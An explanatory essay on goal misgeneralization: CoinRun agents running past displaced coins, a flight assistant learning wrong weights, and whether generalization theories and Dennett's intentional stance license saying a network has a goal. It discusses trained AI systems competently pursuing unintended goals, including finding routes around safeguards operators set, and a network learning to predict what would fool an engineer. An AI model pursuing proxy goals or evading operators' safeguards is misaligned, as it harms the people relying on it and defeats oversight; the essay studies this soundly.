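# From predicting a neural network's behaviour to saying which goal it has

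## Two kinds of claim about a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them automatically until the network does well on a set of examples or tasks. Researchers make two kinds of claim about the trained network. Some are about its outputs, meaning what it will return for a given input, while others are about what goal it is trying to achieve. AI safety research relies heavily on claims about goals, because one of its main concerns is that a capable system will pursue an objective its designers never intended. When a system stays competent in new situations but pursues such an objective there, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It can happen even if the designers gave correct feedback throughout training. Theories of generalization are attempts to describe what networks do with inputs they did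 not meet in training, so they concern outputs. The justification for moving from a claim about outputs to a claim about goals is less clear than the literature sometimes suggests, and this problem is already present in the founding experiment.

### A coin at the end of the level

The experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, and only the coin gives a reward. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent (here, a network that receives the screen image and picks the next move) cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

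In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At test time, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still ran and jumped through the levels competently, but mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

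Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more. For comparison, they computed how often an agent that ignores the coin would reach it by accident, by treating the coin as invisible. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have slightly influenced their moves.

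Later replications suggest that this influence is small or absent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with the coin always at the end earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A blind policy that cycled through three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's figure is weak evidence that it had partly learned to go for coins. Their baseline differs from the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from better handling of monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall while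 the coin was in view behind the agent.

### What the word "goal" adds

Here are two things one might say about this agent:

- It will move right in these levels.
- Its goal is to reach the right end.

The same recordings seem to support both claims, so the two are easy to confuse. But the prediction covers only the levels that somebody has specified, while the goal attribution (the statement that a system has a particular goal) also has implications for other levels. Suppose that in an unspecified level, the only route to the right end begins with a long detour to the left. The prediction "It will move right in these levels" doesn't apply there. Someone who attributes the goal of reaching the right end to the agent, and who thinks it can find the route, should expect it to take the detour.

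An old way to test whether something has a goal is to put an obstacle in its way. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The filings press against a card placed in their way, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds a way round. James wrote that with a lover "it is the end which is fixed", while the path can vary.

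The CoinRun agent gives a mixed result on this test. It gets past obstacles in arrangements it has never met before, as Romeo would, but its jumping against the wall looks more like the filings. The jumping isn't decisive, because arriving in training meant touching the coin, which ended the level, so training never shaped what the agent does after it arrives. Langosco and colleagues ran a better check by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the network's separate estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. So "keep moving right" may be a better description than "reach the right end". Distinguishing the two required a separating case, a situation in which two candidate goals lead to different actions, and neither the training levels nor the levels with displaced coins provided one.

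Attributing a goal also sets a standard of success. If the character dies in the lava halfway, the prediction "it will move right" is partly false, but the goal attribution can still be true, because the agent may have been heading for the end and failed. Running past the coin is a mistake only by the designers' standard, not by the standard of the attributed goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which the agent stays stuck on the left near some monsters. They explain that it is "too afraid" to go near them, and apologise in a footnote for the anthropomorphism. It may be possible to give that explanation in less human terms. But anyone who counts contrary behaviour as a failed attempt needs some limit on how much to count that way, or no behaviour could be evidence against the attribution.

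### How training leaves the matter open

A network's input-output function is the complete mapping from its inputs to its outputs, whatever happens inside. For a system that acts, this function is its policy, which maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. The training distribution is the range of situations the system meets in training and how often each occurs. A later change in that range, such as moving the coin, is a distribution shift, and inputs of a kind that was absent or rare in training are off-distribution.

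A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions. In training, it supplies the feedback. The CoinRun agent, for example, received ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Researchers also use reward functions as hypotheses about what a finished system pursues. The reward function that seems to describe the trained CoinRun agent's behaviour gives points for getting to the right, not for the coin.

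Shah and colleagues describe what they call the standard picture of misgeneralization. Each setting θ of the network's parameters gives a function f_θ, and training searches these functions for one that scores well on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well there but give different outputs on the test data. In CoinRun, θ₁ might move the character to the coin while θ₂ moves it to the right. Which setting training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and also on inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture and training method favours one function over others that fit the training data equally well.

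They work through one case small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features and dislikes stops most. The training data contain two of her choices, and in both she took a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop. If c, s and n are the assistant's weights on cost, stops and night, it reproduces both choices when 3c ≥ s, n ≥ c + s and c + n ≥ s. Alice's weights satisfy these conditions, but so do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive flights and night flights. With those weights, the assistant books the worst flight in the test by Alice's preferences.

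*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives another example of this pattern, in which a network learns to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the network may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they make different predictions on code that would fool the engineer.

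The rival functions don't need to score exactly equally either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a training distribution in which a share α of the levels separates the intended goal (the objective the designers meant) from some proxy goal. In all other levels, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum. If it can end at any policy within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it may end at the proxy-pursuing policy.

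That result establishes only a possibility, since it leaves out inductive bias. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated mouse in small mazes. In two of their three environments, standard training went wrong until about 10% of the training levels were separating cases, while in the third about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked so well in CoinRun is therefore specific to that game and training setup, and it would be unwise to assume it applies elsewhere.

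Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't predict whether training will yield the intended behaviour or the unintended one, which would require a theory of inductive bias. Even a perfect theory of that kind would only pick out a function, θ₁ or θ₂, and nothing in the framework so far refers to goals.

### Breaking down and going astray

The concept of a goal enters with the distinction between two ways a system can fail off-distribution. In capability misgeneralization, the system stops acting competently. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order with the help of an expert bot that demonstrated it. When they flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the edge of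 the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though its rewards were part of its input. It did far worse than it would have by doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

This is largely why the distinction matters for safety. An incompetent system causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can, as Langosco and colleagues point out, use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The remedies also differ. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) imagine a system that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores them. Better prediction should reduce capability misgeneralization.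 But if the scoring is biased, better prediction makes the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes, so an improvement that looks good on most tests does harm.

These warnings depend on what a goal attribution adds to a prediction. They matter most if a system will find new routes to its goal when someone blocks the old ones, including those its operators block on purpose. A system that only has a habit of moving right may also do damage, but nobody should expect it to work around a safeguard.

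### The missing premise

Set out as an argument, the usual reading of CoinRun runs as follows:

1. In levels with the coin at the right end, the network's outputs take the character to the right end.
2. In levels with the coin elsewhere, its outputs still take the character to the right end, mostly past the coin.
3. Therefore the network's goal is to reach the right end.

The premises mention levels, outputs and positions, but only the conclusion mentions a goal, so it doesn't follow without a further premise that connects goals to those terms. More evidence of the same sort won't supply that premise. A million extra test levels would help rule out rival descriptions, and a complete theory of generalization would give the network's output on every possible level, but the result would still be a list of inputs and outputs.

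"Its goal is to reach the right end" may just be shorthand for such a list. Even then, the missing premise is still needed, as a rule for which lists the shorthand abbreviates: how many levels, how much wandering and dying along the way, and what happens at a permeable wall.

The experimental papers mostly word their claims with care. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward, and grant that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write of policies that behave "as if" in pursuit of the proxy. Strictly, this means only that the policy's actions match those that would maximise some reward function, which is still a claim about outputs. They also use "goal" to mean a reward function, which defines what a goal is but not what it takes for a network to have one. Others go further. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal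 for governing systems of many AI agents, counts the CoinRun result and others like it among "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". Goals may have emerged, but the experiments show this only when combined with an account of what it means for a network to have a goal.

Borderline cases show how much such a view matters. Shah and colleagues discuss a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow around them. It then called any animal in snow a wolf, which they suggest can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Many people would accept that the CoinRun agent has a goal of moving right but hesitate to say that the classifier has a goal of detecting snow, yet the description in terms of two parameter settings fits both equally well. The flight assistant is the easy case because its designers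 wrote a program that picks whatever maximises a weighted sum, and the weights can be read as its goal without much argument. Nobody wrote such a component into the CoinRun network.

Here, a bridge principle is a rule for drawing conclusions about goals from premises about functions, internals or training. The name comes from the philosophy of science. Ernest Nagel held that when scientists derive the laws of one theory from another with a different vocabulary, they need extra statements to link the terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, he allowed that such a link might be a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact, and he wanted the links to be well established rather than arbitrary. Attributing a single goal requires less than deriving a whole theory, and a one-way rule ("a system that does this has that goal") would be enough.

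Nagel's distinction is still useful, because what could count against a bridge principle depends on which kind of principle it is. If having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern, experiments like the one with the permeable wall can in principle settle whether a network has one. If the principle is a convention, two laboratories might disagree about whether a network has a goal without either being wrong about the network. If it is an empirical claim, for example that agents which behave like this one contain an internal state that represents the goal and steers them towards it, someone has to look inside the agents to check.

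There are four main accounts of when a system has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance attributes a goal to a system when treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it does. Behavioural definitions and measures attribute a goal when the system's actions meet a stated test, for instance when pursuit of some reward function explains them better than a rival hypothesis without goals. Accounts based on internal representations require more than behaviour. Ngo and colleagues, for example, ask whether a policy consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Accounts based on training history attribute a goal according to which effects of the system's past behaviour led training to reinforce that behaviour.

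## What theories of generalization predict about a network's function

A theory of generalization uses a network's architecture, training method and training data to predict something about the trained network's outputs. Some theories predict only the average error on new inputs. Others give a probability for every function that fits the data, a prediction for each separate input, or a ranking of the regions of parameter space where training might end. The CoinRun agent is a good test for all of them because its interesting behaviour, running past the coin to the end of the level, appeared only on levels left out of training.

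### Bounds on average error

Classical learning theory bounds a model's error on new inputs by measuring how many different functions the model could express. Large networks can express nearly any function, including one that fits random labels on a set of photographs, so these bounds don't rule out any error rate. To get a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the theorist assigns a prior probability to every function before seeing the data. A function that fits the data then gets a strong guarantee if its prior probability was high, however many other functions the network could express.

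Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a version for learners that fit their training data perfectly. Suppose a learner draws functions from the prior until one of them fits all m training examples. Let P(U) be the chance that a single draw fits, and let ε be the error to expect from the function the learner ends up with. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

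−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and δ = 0.05, the bound limits the expected error to 5% even if only one draw in e^500 (about 10^217) from the prior fits the examples. If the labels were coin tosses, a draw would typically fit them with a probability of only about one in 2^10,000, and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing.

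Researchers call a generalization bound non-vacuous if it beats guessing. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), such bounds now exist for models with millions or even billions of parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that many of these bounds hold for a compressed, quantized (stored with less precise numbers) or randomised version of the network, and may not hold for the original.

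A more serious limitation here is that ε is only the chance of a wrong output on inputs from the training distribution. In CoinRun, a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that goes to the end of the level both succeed on that distribution. If the prior gives each a reasonable probability, each gets a good guarantee, and both guarantees are correct. So no bound of this kind can yield the prediction "moves right".

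A worst-case guarantee would be more useful, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one. They consider training against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the policy has the most regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. If the policy's worst-case regret ends up within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible under every distribution over those levels. That would rule out the CoinRun failure, provided that the adversary can move the coin and the reward is still correct when it does. But the theorem is about an idealised training method. In their experiments, the practical versions did better than standard training and still failed in some cases.

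### Probabilities for whole functions

Many different parameter settings produce the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule that maps each setting to its function the parameter-function map, and they measured how unevenly it distributes settings among functions. Their test network took seven yes-or-no inputs and returned a yes or a no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions. When they chose parameters at random, some functions turned up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, none would realistically turn up twice, even in their largest sample of ten billion settings. They estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

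The common functions were also simple ones. This fits a bound that they take from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. K̃(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces f. No general procedure can compute that length, so the estimate relies on substitutes, such as how much a standard compression method can shorten the list of f's outputs. If a = 1, adding ten bits to K̃(f) lowers the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 1,024. The formula gives only an upper bound, but random draws mostly produce functions whose probabilities are close to it.

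All this concerns random networks. To apply it to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training samples almost uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the data well. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same data from different random starting values, and counted how often each function came up. These frequencies correlated strongly with the Bayesian posterior, which here is the probability of each function if one drew parameters at random and kept only those that fit the data. They concluded that the inductive bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map, with SGD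 responsible for smaller differences.

Later work has made the conclusion of those experiments conditional. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested the related idea that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of the parameter space. It used small image classifiers in which every parameter is +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics that estimates how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical setting of the basic network that fit the training data classified 28.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 images, the typical setting reached 75.0% and SGD reached 81.7%. The advantage of gradient-based training mostly shrank with more data in the other networks too, but at 600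 images it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points.

Whether the volume idea holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for matrix factorization, a simplified type of network, the idea fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. So random sampling is a rough guide to what training finds, and its accuracy depends on the network and the amount of data.

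A theory of this type could predict how likely the CoinRun agent is to move right if the test set included levels with displaced coins. Mingard and colleagues identify a function with the labels it gives on a chosen test set, so the posterior would give that probability directly. The calculation would need the architecture, the distribution of starting parameters and the training data. It would also need the displaced levels, since two policies that differ only outside the test set count as the same function. Showing that most functions that fit the training data "generalize well" wouldn't be enough because, as Pakman and colleagues point out, that phrase has no meaning until someone chooses the inputs to test on.

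One quick way to apply the complexity formula is to compare what each policy has to do. Both policies have to deal with obstacles, but one that seeks the coin also has to find it, so the policy that ignores the coin plausibly has the shorter description. Langosco and colleagues similarly suggest that agents may learn proxies because proxies rely on simpler features. But this argument is easier to make after seeing the result. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. In English, "go to the yellow thing" is no shorter than "go to the line". The prediction depends on how easily this particular network can extract colour and shape from pixels, which the wording of the goals doesn't show.

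### Predictions for single inputs

As a network's layers get wider without limit, its behaviour approaches that of much simpler methods. One is kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input by taking a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, as measured by a formula called a kernel. Another is the Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with random parameters. The network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a standard formula updates that distribution on the training data. Mingard and colleagues used this to approximate their posterior. Both methods give a prediction for each new input, including inputs unlike any in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) adds a formula for the error when the test inputs come from a different distribution from the training inputs.

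A toy version of CoinRun shows where such a prediction comes from. Describe each situation by two numbers. Let r be +1 if the end of the level lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and let c be the same for the coin. Measure the similarity of two situations by s²·r·r′ + c·c′, where a larger s gives the end of the level more influence. In training, r and c are both +1 and the correct output is +1, meaning "go right". Kernel regression then gives any new situation the output

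(s²·r + c) / (s² + 1).

With the coin behind the agent, r is 1 and c is −1. If s = 3, the output is 0.8 and the model goes right, away from the coin. If s = 1/3, the output is −0.8 and the model goes left, toward the coin. The training data are identical in both cases, so only s determines which way the model goes.

For the real game, the network's architecture would determine the kernel, which would then give a prediction for each screen. This has an advantage over the complexity argument, because nobody would have to name "moves right" as a candidate beforehand. But in the simplest infinite-width theories the kernel stays fixed during training, whereas practical networks also learn which features to use. In CoinRun, this would mean that s changes during training.

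A theory can sometimes predict a network's individual outputs without assuming infinite width. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) predicts the images that particular trained networks generate, using the training images, two properties of the architecture and one fitted quantity. The median r² (the share of the variation that the prediction explains) was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image collections. For networks that also use attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another, it fell to about 0.77 on the one collection reported. This is an older result on a special kind of network, but it is close to what a complete theory of a network's function would look like. Such a theory would still predict only an image for each input.

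### Regions of parameter space

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns how much of the parameter space around a solution has nearly the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂² near one solution but w₁² near another, because w₂ makes no difference there. The settings whose loss is below a small tolerance t form a disc of area πt around the first solution and a strip of width 2√t around the second. In general, the volume of such settings shrinks roughly like t^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A low value means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, and such solutions count as simple in the theory.

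The Bayesian posterior over parameters gives each setting a weight that falls exponentially with its total loss on the n training examples. In effect, it tolerates an average loss about 1/n above the minimum, so the weight of a whole region is roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where L is the average loss at the solution. The negative logarithm of this weight is called the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The posterior gives more probability to the region with the lower free energy. If two solutions fit equally well, the nL terms cancel. If their λ values differ by 1, their free energies differ by log n, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution are n to 1. That is 10,000 to 1 with 10,000 examples and a million to 1 with a million. These odds are approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms, the largest of which is of order log log n. At n = 10,000, a term of that size could change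 the odds by a factor of about nine in either direction.

A better fit can outweigh the extra complexity. In the same example, the posterior favours the complex solution once its average loss is lower by more than 9.2/10,000, or about 0.0009. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues apply this trade-off to alignment. They consider a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one that fits the data slightly better. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the aligned solution, but with less data it favours the misaligned one, even though the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly.

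CoinRun's original training levels are a harder case, because both policies fit them equally well. The free-energy formula then implies that more levels of the same kind only strengthen the preference for whichever policy has the lower λ. Predicting "moves right" would therefore require λ for both policies. Researchers usually estimate λ by sampling parameters around a given setting, so they must already have a network that follows each policy before the theory can rank the two. They must also watch what each network does, because λ describes the surroundings of a parameter setting and does not identify the policy.

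The ratio of 10,000 to 1 describes the posterior, which weighs all settings at once. SGD follows a single path from a random starting point and can get stuck, so the odds that training will deliver the simpler solution may differ. According to the calculations in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), for the two to agree, the random noise in SGD's steps would have to be equally strong in every direction, stay constant throughout training, and have the right overall strength. Real training doesn't generally meet these conditions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and work from the hypothesis that the solutions SGD favours change over the course of training much as those the posterior favours change with increasing n. In support they cite a study of small transformers (the type of network behind language models), in which training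 first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a memorising solution with a higher one.

### When the policy makes its own data

Most of this theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, which is only partly true in reinforcement learning. CoinRun's levels are drawn that way, but the screens the network sees within a level depend on its own moves, which change during training. An agent that has learned to run right will rarely see what happens if it turns back. Forecasts are also more fragile, because after one wrong prediction early in a level, the agent is somewhere other than forecast and every later prediction is about the wrong screen.

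Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss and whole episodes in place of examples. To judge a candidate policy from episodes that an older policy produced, they weight each episode by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to produce it. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the weight is the product, over all steps, of the candidate's action probability divided by the older policy's. If an episode has ten moves, and the candidate gives each a probability of 0.9 where the older policy gave 0.6, its weight is almost 58. With this reweighting, they prove a free-energy formula of the same form, nG + λ log n, where G is the regret.

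The proof requires that no possible episode earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds when the outcomes of actions are certain and the network can express an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Using reward this way is also odd, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies G by ten. That changes how quickly the posterior shifts from a simple policy to a better one, so predicting when the shift happens requires choosing a scale for the rewards.

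Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in an open 121-cell grid. In 25 training runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The average estimates of λ in these three phases were about 28, 126 and 329, and regret fell sharply at each change of phase. They note that if training had stopped in the middle phase, the result would have looked like a misgeneralizing agent.

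The theory predicts the rise in λ, but many other accounts of learning would also predict that better policies are more complex. The researchers identified the phases from the policies that emerged and then wrote a program to detect them, so the descriptions of the phases didn't come from the theory. The corner phase never appeared with some other settings for how steeply later rewards lose value. During the last phase, the estimate of λ gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, so λ can differ between two networks that behave almost identically. Elliott and colleagues leave open the exact relation between their posterior and SGD.

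*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also applies PAC-Bayes bounds to language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The prior favours parameter changes that have a short description. Such a bound can limit how far the average reward on new prompts falls below the reward in training. The same guarantee would hold for a model that earned its reward in an unintended way, as long as that way kept working on prompts of the same kind.

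### A simple function and a simply described goal

Several of these theories favour solutions that are simple in some sense. A simple goal is not the same as a simple function, so these theories don't directly imply that training favours simple goals. "Get to the cheese" is a short description of a goal. In the open grid, the policy that achieves it is also short: reduce the horizontal or vertical distance to the cheese. If each of the 121 cells can be either open or a wall, the goal is just as short, but there are about 10^36 possible layouts, and the right move depends on the layout. A table of situations and moves would be too long to write out. A compact specification of the policy combines the goal with a world model (here, a picture of how moves and walls work) and a planner (a procedure that turns a goal into a policy, such as a search for the shortest route).

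*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) proves that the best policy can be much harder to compute than the reward it maximizes. Feng and Zhong build decision problems around 3-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. In these problems, small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward and the effects of every action, while computing the best policy is NP-complete, which means as hard as 3-SAT. On standard assumptions, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can represent that policy. A small network could therefore represent some goals and check whether they were met, but could not pursue them optimally.

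In their second family of problems, by contrast, small circuits can also compute the best policy, but computing how much reward that policy will earn is much harder. A network could therefore always make the best move in these problems without computing how much reward to expect.

Whether simplicity bias favours "a short goal plus a planner" depends on how one measures simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time. The goal, world model and planner together form a program for the policy, so if all three are short, the policy is simple by this measure, however long its table would be. A compression method applied to that table may still find no pattern. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before each move, so it may be unable to run a short program that takes a long time. The coefficient λ depends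 on a particular network's parameters, and its definition does not refer to the length of a goal.

In CoinRun, these measures probably don't conflict much. "Keep moving right and jump when something is in the way" is short as a program, compresses well as a table of outputs and takes little computation. This rule also needs no planner, so a bias towards simple functions could explain why the agent runs past the coin even if it has no goal.

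## The intentional stance: goals as predictors of behaviour

According to Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if people could reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. It doesn't need to contain a planner or any internal representation of the goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) defends this as an account of beliefs and desires in general. If this account is right, it supplies the bridge principle that the usual reading of CoinRun lacks.

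### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett compares three strategies of prediction. In the physical stance, one finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and only the physical stance helps.

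The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

As a rule, the interpreter assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If the interpreter attributes a false belief or a harmful desire, it needs a specific explanation of how that belief or desire arose. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard where necessary. In many cases this reasoning singles out one action. Where it doesn't, it can still rule out most of the options. In chess, for example, it can usually eliminate about 90% of the legal moves.

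These rules at first give the wrong answer for the CoinRun agent. Its designers built it to collect coins, so it ought to want coins and turn back for one it has passed. The design stance gives the same wrong prediction. To predict the agent correctly, an interpreter has to attribute a desire to reach the right end of the level, explained by the special story that the coin was always there in training. But knowing the training levels shows only that the agent might have this desire. The interpreter still needs to see what the agent does when the coin is elsewhere, so the intentional stance doesn't reveal a misgeneralized goal in advance.

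Many people would accept all this as useful advice about prediction. Dennett goes further, though he admits that his arguments had persuaded few people. He holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system that this strategy predicts reliably in many different situations. Having a particular belief means that the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system. By the same reasoning, the agent's goal is to reach the right end if the most predictive interpretation includes that goal.

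Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to a thing only when doing so gives us predictions we didn't already have. This excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly as it should if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. A goal that someone infers from recordings of a network should likewise predict what the network does in levels nobody has recorded yet.

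### Charity and rationality

In 1974, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each discussed how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, a task known as radical interpretation. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* considers a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't begin with detailed knowledge of what the speaker believes, so they have to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the sentences together. Davidson draws a parallel with decision theory, in which a person's choices depend on how likely they think the outcomes are and how much they want them.

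Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must derive his beliefs and desires from them. Besides his behaviour, these facts include his history, the state of all his parts, and the causal and counterfactual connections between the facts. One principle that guides the derivation is charity, under which Karl should believe and desire what we would in his place. Another is rationalization, under which his beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational, which roughly means that he maximises his expected utility.

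Dennett's instruction to attribute the beliefs and desires a system "ought to have" combines the two principles. Separating them is useful for neural networks, because each faces a different problem there. Rationalization excludes very little by itself, since an interpreter who can choose the beliefs and desires freely can make almost any behaviour look rational. With Karl, charity rules out most of the alternative interpretations, because he presumably learns from evidence much as we do and shares our basic values. We can't assume either about a network. A charitable interpreter would expect the CoinRun agent to want the coin, as a human player would. Predictive success is therefore a more important constraint for networks than for people.

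### A predictor that needs no goals

Robert Nozick raised an objection that also applies to theories of generalization. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. If having beliefs just means being predictable through the intentional stance, then people seem to have beliefs only relative to less capable observers. Dennett's early paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) had encouraged this reading by calling something an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it.

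A perfect theory of generalization would put us in the Martians' position. We could use it to predict the CoinRun agent's move on every screen from its architecture, training method and training data. We could also predict its whole path through any level if we had the game's program. Saying that the agent's goal is to reach the right end would not help us predict anything more about this agent.

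Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by others, would have affected the market in the same way. All of these movements are ways of ordering the shares, and a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern. Dennett adds that Martians who make theories and communicate must at least treat themselves as having beliefs.

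The corresponding pattern in networks would hold across many parameter settings. Two agents trained from different random starting values may press different buttons at the same moment, yet both may run past the coin to the end of the level. Someone who computes each agent's moves separately will get both sets of moves right but may never notice that both agents head for the end of the level.

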